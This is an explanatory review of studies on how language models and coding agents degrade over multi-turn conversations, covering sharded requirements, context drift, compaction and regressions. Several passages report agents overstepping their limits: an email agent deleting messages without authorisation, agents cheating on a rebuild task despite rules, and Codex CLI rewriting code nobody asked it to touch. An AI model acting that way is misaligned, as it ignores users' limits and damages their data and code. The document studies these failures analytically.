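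Reducing the randomness can also make a single attempt less likely to succeed. In a simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral 2 did about equally well at its usual temperature and at 0.

The 52.9% figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Bjarnason and colleagues could tell because the benchmark includes tests that score each attempt. A user who picked one of the five at random would get a correct one 34.4% of the time. Tests also don't show which of two working programs has the better design, so the user still has to compare the libraries and the amount of new code.

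Choosing among attempts works best when they all start from the same files and the user keeps one and discards the rest. In an ordinary session, each turn builds on the last, so a new design in turn 3 has to replace the old one or sit beside it. Trying five storage designs in the first turn of the expense tracker would use some tokens and take some time to read. Moving to SQLAlchemy in turn 3 means rewriting working storage code and checking that the new code can still read the user's saved expenses.

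## What goes wrong when requirements arrive one at a time

Users often discover what they want only after trying a program, so the first request is incomplete. The model has to build something from it and then revise the result as more details arrive. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them the same information either all at once or in pieces. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

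### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The experiment used existing test problems with complete instructions. A language model split each instruction into "shards", each holding one piece of information, and reworded them as chat messages. The researchers then checked and edited every set by hand. The first shard always gives the general goal. In one problem, it is only a request for a Python function that works out whether a bank account ever goes below zero. Later shards give the input format (a list of whole numbers), the starting balance (0) and what the function should return.

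In the main condition, called sharded, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the shards but revealed at most one per turn, whichever fitted the conversation best. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when that model gave a correct answer or no shards were left. Only the best answer counted, so a model had several chances in a sharded conversation but only one with the full instruction.

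Four other conditions help to explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi (2025), the longer first version of the paper, gives average scores out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks:

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the shards as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
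| Sharded | One new shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a final message repeating every shard | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new shard per turn, with all earlier shards repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The concatenated condition tests whether the rewording lost information. Across all 15 models and six tasks, its scores averaged 95.1% of those for the full instruction, so most of the drop came from spreading the information over several turns. Length is unlikely to be the cause, because most tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens and all of them fitted within 20,000.

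Splitting an instruction across just two turns made GPT-4o's results less consistent. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with two shards and 71 with eight.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one instruction, the three measures are

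average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes a model's good runs, and unreliability is the difference between its good and bad runs. Laban and Hayashi illustrate this with ten instructions, each run ten times. With full instructions, a model solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth, so P = 90, A = 90 and U = 0. In sharded conversations, P falls to 60. If the model now solves six instructions every time and never solves the other four, A = 60 and U = 0, so the whole loss is in aptitude. If it instead solves nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, A stays at 90 and U rises to 90.

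Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so most of the drop in performance came from unreliability. The same model with the same instruction scored about 50 points lower in a bad sharded run than in a good one.

"Aptitude" is a generous measure for tasks that are either right or wrong. With the usual percentile calculation, an instruction solved in two runs out of ten still gets an aptitude of 100. The result therefore shows that models can still sometimes solve the problem, though a user may need many attempts. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then starting a new conversation with that message.

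Lowering the temperature doesn't make sharded conversations reliable. With full instructions, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations unreliability stayed at around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply changes the replies that follow, much as it does in the agent runs described in the previous section.

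### Results on the code task

The code task used 100 short Python problems, 45 of them from HumanEval. The published scores of the 15 models average 72.1 for full instructions, 65.6 for concatenated shards and 50.6 for sharded conversations. The drop from full instructions to sharded conversations is about 30%. Nearly a third of that drop also occurred with concatenated shards, so rewording mattered more for code than for the tasks overall. Database query scores fell far more, from 87.6 to 35.6.

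The size of the drop on code also varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.0 to 65.6, while o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, fell from 86.4 to 53.0. Every problem asked for a single function, and the models had no files to read and no way to run their code.

### Why early answers cause trouble

Laban and colleagues proposed four causes: answering too early, making wrong assumptions, relying on earlier wrong answers, and writing ever longer answers. These can feed into one another. Asked only whether an account goes below zero, a model might write a function that takes an opening balance as an input. When the user later explains that the balance starts at 0, the model may set a default value and leave the unneeded input in place. (This example is invented.)

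The evidence on early answers comes from code and arithmetic, because in the other four tasks the models nearly always answered in the first turn. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the second case.

This comparison probably overstates the harm, because a model that waits has more information when it first answers. The grouping may also be flawed. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct first attempt was also the last turn. If Laban and Hayashi measured progress against the turns that actually took place, those successes would all be in the last group.

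The evidence on wrong assumptions is less direct. Laban and Hayashi suspected that longer replies contain more assumptions, but didn't count them. On code, conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 on average, compared with 42.5 for those with the longest.

Answers also grew as conversations went on. By the end of a sharded conversation, they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction, depending on the task. Even correct programs were 27% longer, averaging 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 with full instructions. This is consistent with models adding to old answers instead of replacing them.

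The recap condition gives the best evidence that earlier answers do harm. Its final message repeated every requirement and told the model that its previous solutions were wrong. The model therefore had all the information given in the concatenated condition, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in that condition and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts.

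Repeating the requirements still helped. Recap recovered about half of each model's loss. Snowball recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's, but it is easier to use in practice because it doesn't require knowing which turn will be the last.

### Intent mismatch as a rival explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but explain it differently. In their view, guessing early is reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and a guess suits the average user. Trouble starts when the user's next message adds a detail without saying that the guess was wrong, and the model takes this as approval. Liu and colleagues split the process into two steps:

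P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it understands the request correctly, but understands only 60% of conversations correctly. If a wrong understanding never produces a right answer, it succeeds 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues put the loss in the second factor, and argue that larger models or better training can't fix it alone because the user's messages leave too much unsaid.

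To test this, they added a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model doing the task receives only the rewritten request. The mediator also gets a short list of rules, which another model drew up by comparing a few failed conversations with the corresponding full instructions. On the same code problems, with the shards in a fixed logical order, the scores were:

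| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 98.3 | 78.4 | 86.1 |

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that looked up facts from earlier turns, its code score rose only from 51.4 to 52.8. A plain summary raised it to 57.1.

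The mediator's success doesn't show which explanation is right, though, because the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the old wrong answers from the context of the model doing the task. One of the generated rules for the mediator was to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. This would help under either explanation.

The formula also leaves out any effect the rest of the conversation has on a model's answer once the model has understood the request. The recap results count against this, since scores were still well below the concatenated ones even though the final message left little doubt about what the user wanted. The concatenated results are also a problem for Liu and colleagues. Without the model's replies, the user's fragments worked nearly as well as the full instruction, so they can't have lacked the necessary information.

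A direct test would give a model the mediator's rewritten request twice, once in a new conversation and once at the end of the old one. The two scores should be about the same if misunderstanding explains the drop, whereas the score in the old conversation should be lower if the cause is reliance on earlier answers. Recap comes close to this test and suggests that both causes matter, but it covered only two models, both now old.

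*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back in the early turns and then answer as they would have answered the complete instruction, which largely closed the gap. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training can't fix the problem, at least when the missing details eventually arrive.

### Newer models and coding agents

The effect is smaller in newer models but hasn't gone away. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban and his team had repeated the six tasks on current models and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python problems. Results still vary a lot between models and set-ups. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost more than half its code score.

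Outside programming, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found a milder version of this problem with questions that require several facts. The performance of ten models fell 17% when the question came in pieces. When the models could draw on retrieved documents, their performance fell 11.7% and their unreliability rose by 47%.

Coding agents can do better when requirements arrive gradually. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models 61 tasks in existing software projects, using Claude Code as the harness. The agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when they received the same requirements one stage at a time. All 12 models improved. When the user also reported failures, the agents completed 64.1%.

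This is the opposite of what Laban and colleagues found, for several possible reasons. An agent given one request at a time gets a new round of work for each, while an agent given the full list has one session to do everything. Agents can also read the current files and run the program, so they depend less on the conversation.

The kind of requirement probably matters too. In the tasks of Feng and colleagues, each stage adds behaviour to an existing program, whereas in the sharded problems a new detail can change the whole answer. Laban and Hayashi found no drop on a translation task in which each turn added two more sentences to translate. Putting the newest expenses at the top of the expense tracker is a similar addition, but allowing several categories per expense is more like a late shard, because it changes how the program stores every expense.

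When a new requirement brought information that hadn't been available before, agents in the Feng experiment implemented it on the first response 77.3% of the time. Some of those responses still left earlier requirements unfinished.

Even so, gradual requests don't always help agents. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) also compared the two approaches on the same coding tasks and final tests. Every model scored lower when a simulated user revealed the requirements one at a time, and the agents used more steps and tokens. One difference is that Feng and colleagues ordered the requirements so that each stage built on earlier ones, and left out anything that already worked. A user who mentions details in a less convenient order may cause more rework.

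A model's score on a complete request is also a poor guide to how it will do over several turns. In *UserSWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 solved more tasks in the first turn than any other agent. GPT-6 Astra was last of the four leading agents until the third turn, but by the eighth it had solved the most. The four finished close together, each solving between 76.4% and 81.9% of tasks.

### Asking before building

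If early guesses cause the trouble, the model could ask clarifying questions instead. Ong and Vikati's survey of tool choices showed that models seldom do this by default. Laban and Hayashi cite a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions.

Telling a model to expect missing details helps only slightly. When Laban and colleagues added a hint that the conversation would probably have several turns and an incomplete request, scores rose by about 1%. Part of the difficulty is noticing that something is missing. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which agents solved more software issues with answers from a user, but had trouble recognising which issues were incomplete.

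*ClarEval* (2026) tests this skill by altering HumanEval problems in three ways: leaving out part of the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Its instructions tell the model to ask when details are missing, so models may do better at this in the benchmark than they do for users by default.

Questions work best for things the user already knows. Before building the expense tracker, an agent could have asked whether an expense can belong to more than one category. But some requirements occur to the user only after seeing the first version, and for those the agent has to be good at revising its work.

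### How realistic the simulated users are

Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably understates the problem, because the simulated user was simple and always supplied all the information in the end, which real people often don't do. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat and included everything only 34% of the time.

Other evidence also suggests that simulated users make tasks too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

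In one respect, though, the simulated user in the sharded conversations was harder to work with than many real users. It supplied the next detail without objecting to a wrong assumption, whereas a person who sees a wrong result may say so at once. Feng and colleagues' agents did best when they received such corrections. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries on customer-service tasks and found bias in both directions. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

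Real conversations may also add new requirements less steadily than sharded ones, which keep adding details until the model succeeds or the details run out. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of the conversations it examined, at least one requirement appeared only in messages before the final one. But the final message added a new kind of requirement only about 18% of the time.

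## What context drift is and how it arises

The sharded conversations in the previous section were short, at most about 20,000 tokens. A coding session can grow many times longer, and developers often blame "context drift" when an agent ignores an instruction late in a session or rewrites code it should have left alone. People use the phrase loosely, for anything from forgetting a rule to a gradual change in style. Here it means the growing gap between what the context leads the model to do and what it should do, given the user's active requirements and the actual state of the workspace.

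The gap can open in at least four ways. The examples below are invented and continue the expense tracker.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | An instruction is still in the context but has less influence among so much other text. | In turn 1 the user writes "don't add any libraries". By turn 30 that line sits among 150,000 tokens of code and test output, and the agent installs a date library. |
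| Loss | Compaction replaces the transcript with a summary that omits the instruction. | The summary lists the finished features but not the rule about libraries. |
| Staleness | The context describes files or settings that have since changed. | The user renames a database column by hand. The agent, which read the old file in turn 2, writes a query with the old name. |
| Self-conditioning | The model's own earlier mistakes make further mistakes likelier. | The agent stores one amount as text instead of a number, then does the same with the next three. |

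These problems need different remedies. Repeating the rule about libraries may help with dilution or loss, but it won't help an agent that has an outdated copy of a file. Compacting the context earlier reduces dilution but creates more chances for loss.

### Dilution

The best-known early evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which gave models a question and a set of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document came first or last and lower when it was in the middle, as McMillan (2026) recounts in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*.

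Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 later models on finding one sentence in a long text. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, so a harder question couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less alike. The sentence's position made no notable difference this time.

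Chroma also added near-misses to the text, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about writing advice from a college classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. A coding transcript can easily contain near-misses, such as three successive versions of the same function.

The effect persists in more recent tests. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. All 26 were less accurate at the greater length, with a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. However, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that padding each item with irrelevant text barely changed performance. The padding was labeled as irrelevant, which may have made it easy to ignore.

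A long context can also help agents because it holds useful information. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks lasting up to 12 hours. The version with a million-token window scored higher throughout than the version with a 200,000-token window, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. But in *No Reset* (2026), where agents worked through a series of software tasks in one session, keeping up to 900,000 tokens of history lowered every model's score, by 15.1 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The results may differ because the older text in *EdgeBench* was about the current task, while much of it in *No Reset* was about finished tasks.

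Some apparent dilution is just the difficulty of long tasks. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that agents did worse on tasks that needed more dependent repairs, even among runs with similar context lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which studied business decisions, not programming, found that compressing the context made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Padding the context lowered success overall but did not speed up that decline.

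Developers' complaints usually involve standing instructions, which none of these experiments tests. McMillan tested them in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, using the project's rules file, which contains such instructions. One rule required every function the agent wrote or changed to begin with a particular comment. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so its presence is a good sign that the agent was following the rule.

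File length hardly affected compliance, which was between 60% and 68% for files of 25 to 500 lines, and moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference. But the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent generated. At that rate, compliance that starts at 80% falls to about 63% after 15 more functions.

McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied by task. It was strong when the agent built a dashboard but had no clear overall direction when the agent added a login system. The pattern also can't be attributed to dilution alone, because once the agent has written a function without the comment, that function becomes an example for the next one, which is closer to self-conditioning.

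In real projects, rules don't seem to fade so evenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 agent-written commits (saved sets of changes) against the projects' rules files. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but the rules split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Agents can't have gradually stopped following a rule they never followed. However, half of the rules applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter to only one, so the split is probably less sharp than it looks.

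### Loss through compaction

Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an email agent to suggest messages for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule.

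Wang and colleagues then inserted similar rules into other long transcripts, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. They also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, paired with the coding runs that had resolved those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

Most of the models that wrote those summaries were fairly small. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used stronger ones in a coding harness. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet use, and no wrapping or adapting the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost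 rule rarely came back. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

The most relevant figures for unrelated changes come from 44 real coding sessions, in which Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them overall, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
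|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent that no longer has the request for an export button in its context can still find the export code in the workspace, but nothing in the files shows that the user said to leave that code alone. This would also explain why compacting more often had little effect on the two newer models' benchmark scores, since those scores measure the finished work and the agent can reread its files.

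A separate list preserves the user's rules better than a summary does. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, collect the rules and attach them to each summary. This kept over 90% of the inserted rules.

### Staleness

In the experiments on staleness, the agent has the relevant information in an outdated form. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, measured this for Backslash Security, a company that sells security software for coding agents. Claude Code read a setting from a file, the setting changed without the agent being told, and the next request depended on it. In matched control runs, where the setting didn't change, the agent never wrote a wrong value.

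In one test, the setting that requires users to log in changed from off to on. Both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 then wrote a production configuration with login turned off in 10 of 12 runs. In another, the project moved to a new database server. Sonnet 5 wrote the old address in 11 of 12 runs and Opus 5 in one. These rates don't show how often staleness causes trouble in ordinary work, because they varied between batches and every test changed a value that mattered.

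Claude Code partly protects against this by refusing to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. But in the login test the agent read one file and wrote to another, so that check never applied. Rereading the first file just before using the value avoids the problem.

Rules files can also become outdated, which can directly cause unrelated edits. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

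Codex CLI went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote existing code to match the file. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the user had asked only for a new feature. In 17 of the 20 runs, the project's original tests then failed. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes priority over documentation, the rewrites stopped and every run passed the tests.

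Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the rules file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Models are trained to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text in a file or web page can't take control. The outdated rule therefore outranks the current code. Opening a fresh session wouldn't have helped, because each run was already a single request in a new session, and the gap between the rules file and the code had developed before it began.

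### Self-conditioning

A long task gives a model more chances to go wrong even if its error rate stays constant. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t, which falls to one half at

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability of 0.99, its chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and on every turn it adds the number for one named word to a running total. Larger models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the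 conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone has an effect. Adding more errors to a history of the same length lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after a faulty one, so size alone doesn't prevent self-conditioning.

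Reasoning before answering seems to prevent this effect, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without this mode, removing old turns from the context also helped, while telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

This may explain why old wrong answers hurt GPT-4o's performance in the recap conversations, while a failed transcript did no clear harm to the newer gpt-5.4-mini when it retried bug fixes. Current coding agents mostly use models that reason before answering, so an old mistake in the transcript, rather than in the files, may do less harm than it used to.

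### Whether drift keeps growing

It is easy to assume that drift gets worse with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a limited level instead. They measured it by comparing two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same conversation:

D_t = Σ q_t(y) · ln( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

Here q_t is the tested model's probability for token y at turn t, p_t is the reference model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The reference model was GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its context. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities match. If the tested model gives two tokens 90% and 10% while the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. Because D_t measures distance from GPT-4.1, a model could score badly just for wording a good answer differently.

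In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while new requests pulled against those rules. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence went up and down without a steady rise. To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4.

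The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight turns give only seven changes, and in such a short series even a quantity that wanders without limit tends to produce a negative b. A value near −1, such as the −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, would also be expected if each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with nothing pulling it back. The results do show that drift didn't accumulate in these conversations, but they provide little evidence about what would happen by turn 80.

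Reminders of the original goal mostly helped. In the customer conversations, they lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal by 16% to 27%. On the rewriting task, the estimated settling level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. In the email experiment, repeating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

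Whether drift levels off probably depends on the mechanism. Much of the decline in McMillan's experiment came in the first three or four functions, which fits the idea that drift levels off. However, a rule lost from the context through compaction stays lost unless the user or the harness repeats it. Even when drift is stable, its damage can accumulate. An agent that consistently oversteps its instructions in one turn out of five will have made five times as many unwanted changes by turn 50 as by turn 10.

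### The case that drift causes unrelated changes

The common explanation for unrelated changes is that instructions limiting the scope of the work fade or disappear, and the model then reverts to its default behavior, which includes editing more than the user requested.

The explanation assumes that such an instruction existed. The user of the expense tracker never said to keep sqlite3 or leave the date code alone, so no rule from the user could have faded. A harness may supply a general rule of its own, but in the set-up Salle and colleagues describe, the harness's standing instructions go back into the context with each summary, so compaction doesn't remove them.

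When a user does set limits, there is good evidence for the first step under compaction, since summaries of real coding sessions dropped more than a third of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The evidence for dilution is indirect, because McMillan's rule was about adding a comment and didn't limit what the agent could edit.

The second step has some experimental support, though not from programming. In the email experiment, the agent deleted messages in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Losing the rule clearly raised the risk, but most agents that lost it still didn't delete anything. Agents can also break a rule that is still in their context. When agents cheated in the program-rebuilding task, they began before the first compaction, so Salle and colleagues concluded that lost rules couldn't explain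 when the cheating started.

As for the third step, agents do edit beyond the request. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unintended changes inside functions in up to 59.33% of coding cases, depending on the agent and the test, and changes to code that should have stayed the same in up to 21.5%. These figures do not establish the cause. The Codex CLI rewrites show that large unrequested edits can happen on the first request, with a short context and no compaction.

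No experiment described here follows a coding session from a lost scope rule to a larger patch. Salle and colleagues counted the missing rules in real sessions but didn't measure what the agents did next. To test the link, researchers could take sessions just after compaction, give the agent the same files and next request with and without the user's original limits, and count the lines it changed outside the request. Running the same comparison in a new session would show how much of the over-editing happens without drift.

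## How a new request breaks behaviour that used to work

A model can break an old feature while adding a new one, even when every earlier request is still in the context and the new feature works as asked. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by sending six models the same series of eight requests and rerunning the original tests after every turn.

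### Eight requests and one set of tests

The experiment used 542 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+, which add more thorough tests to two older problem sets. The first request asked for a function that solved the problem. The next seven asked for changes that kept the earlier requirements intact, and their wording was the same for every problem apart from details such as the function's name. The models worked in an ordinary chat, so they wrote out the whole program again each time and couldn't run it.

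The score is the share of the original tests that pass, averaged over all problems. The function becomes part of a class at turn 6, so from then on the researchers changed how the tests call it but kept the expected results the same.

| Turn | Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| 2 | Check the input and raise errors if it is invalid | 79.9 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
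| 3 | Also accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 49.5 |
| 4 | Store earlier results for reuse (caching) | 75.1 | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| 5 | Add a further function | 75.1 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 6 | Reorganise the code as a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 47.4 |
| 7 | Add logging and usage statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 47.7 |
| 8 | Speed up the main algorithm | 72.4 | 75.8 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the problems had a lower score at turn 8 than at turn 1. Even among the problems that a model had solved completely at turn 1, between 45.9% and 81.7% failed at least one test by the end. Llama-3.1-8B failed every test on about a third of the problems it had originally solved.

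These figures cover only the behaviour requested in turn 1, because all the tests come from the original problems. A model's score wouldn't change if it added caching at turn 4 and broke it at turn 7, or if it ignored the caching request altogether. The total number of regressions could be higher, and a good score doesn't show that a model followed the later requests.

### Most of the loss came at turns 2 and 3

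GPT-4o lost 17.8 points over the conversation, 14.3 of them at turns 2 and 3. DeepSeek-V3 lost 7.2 of its 11.8 points at those two turns, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 26.6 of its 44.5. Llama's largest single drop, 16.1 points, came later, after the request to speed up the algorithm.

Turns 4 to 7 did little damage to these three models' programs, even though the programs kept growing. GPT-4o's average program went from 28 lines at turn 3 to 79 at turn 7, while the model's score fell by only 1.1 points. This suggests that the kind of request matters more than the length of the conversation. However, every problem had the requests in the same order, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The most fragile programs may have broken at the first change, whatever it was.

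Ma and colleagues conclude that lost behaviour rarely comes back, but two of their other models recovered much of it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 77.5 to 24.7 by turn 3, then rose to 56.8 by turn 6. Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5 to 66.5 between turns 3 and 6. Some of the dip may have come from unfinished answers, since the scoring software treated the raw text as a program when it found no code block. The average "program" from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B grew from 47 lines to 175 at turn 3.

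Scores fell more on problems with longer reference solutions. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by about 11 points when the reference solution was one to three lines long, and by about 20 points when it was nine lines or more.

### Conflicts between new code and old code

To find out what was going wrong, four of the researchers independently labelled 384 answers that had failed at least one test. All four agreed on 277 of them.

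| Class | What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Over-guarding: a new check rejects valid input | 110 | 28.6% |
| Conflict | Semantic collision: new logic contradicts old logic and gives wrong results | 102 | 26.6% |
| Conflict | Parts of the program no longer fit together | 2 | 0.5% |
| Forgotten context | The model forgot an earlier constraint or recalled only part of it | 81 | 21.1% |
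| Accumulation | The program became too complex for the model, or old code went missing in the rewrite | 41 | 10.7% |
| First-turn failure | The original answer was already wrong | 48 | 12.5% |

Conflicts made up 55.7% of the sample. Excluding first-turn failures, which aren't regressions, conflicts made up 64%, forgotten context 24% and accumulation 12%.

Here is an invented case of over-guarding. The expense tracker has a function that adds up a month's spending, and the user enters refunds as negative amounts:

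```
def net(amounts):
    return sum(amounts)
```

The user then asks for input validation, and the model writes this:

```
def net(amounts):
    for a in amounts:
        if not isinstance(a, (int, float)):
            raise TypeError("amounts must be numbers")
        if a < 0:
            raise ValueError("amounts cannot be negative")
    return sum(amounts)
```

The first check is what the user wanted. The second looks just as sensible but rejects refunds:

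```
before:  net([20, -5]) gives 15
after:   net([20, -5]) stops with an error
```

A test that enters the word "lunch" would pass and suggest that the validation works. Only a test of the old behaviour, such as entering a refund, would catch the mistake. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives agents a standing instruction to confirm that valid input still works after they add checks, because a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug.

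A semantic collision produces a wrong answer instead of an error. Suppose a function compares two product codes and correctly treats "007" and "7" as different. The user asks the program to accept numbers written as text, so the model converts both codes to numbers before comparing them. The function now treats them as the same product. (This example is also invented.)

Over-guarding and semantic collisions tend to follow different requests. Requests for error handling and broader input led to 59 of the 110 over-guarding cases. Requests for new functions or better performance led to half of the semantic collisions.

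Most of this breakage happened while the earlier requirement was still in the model's context. The researchers sent the whole conversation at every turn without compacting it, so even the failures labelled as forgotten context didn't come from a lost instruction. The losses were also concentrated at turns 2 and 3, when the context was still short and drift had little time to build up. Context drift is therefore a poor explanation for most of these regressions, in which the models wrote new code that was incompatible with a requirement they still had.

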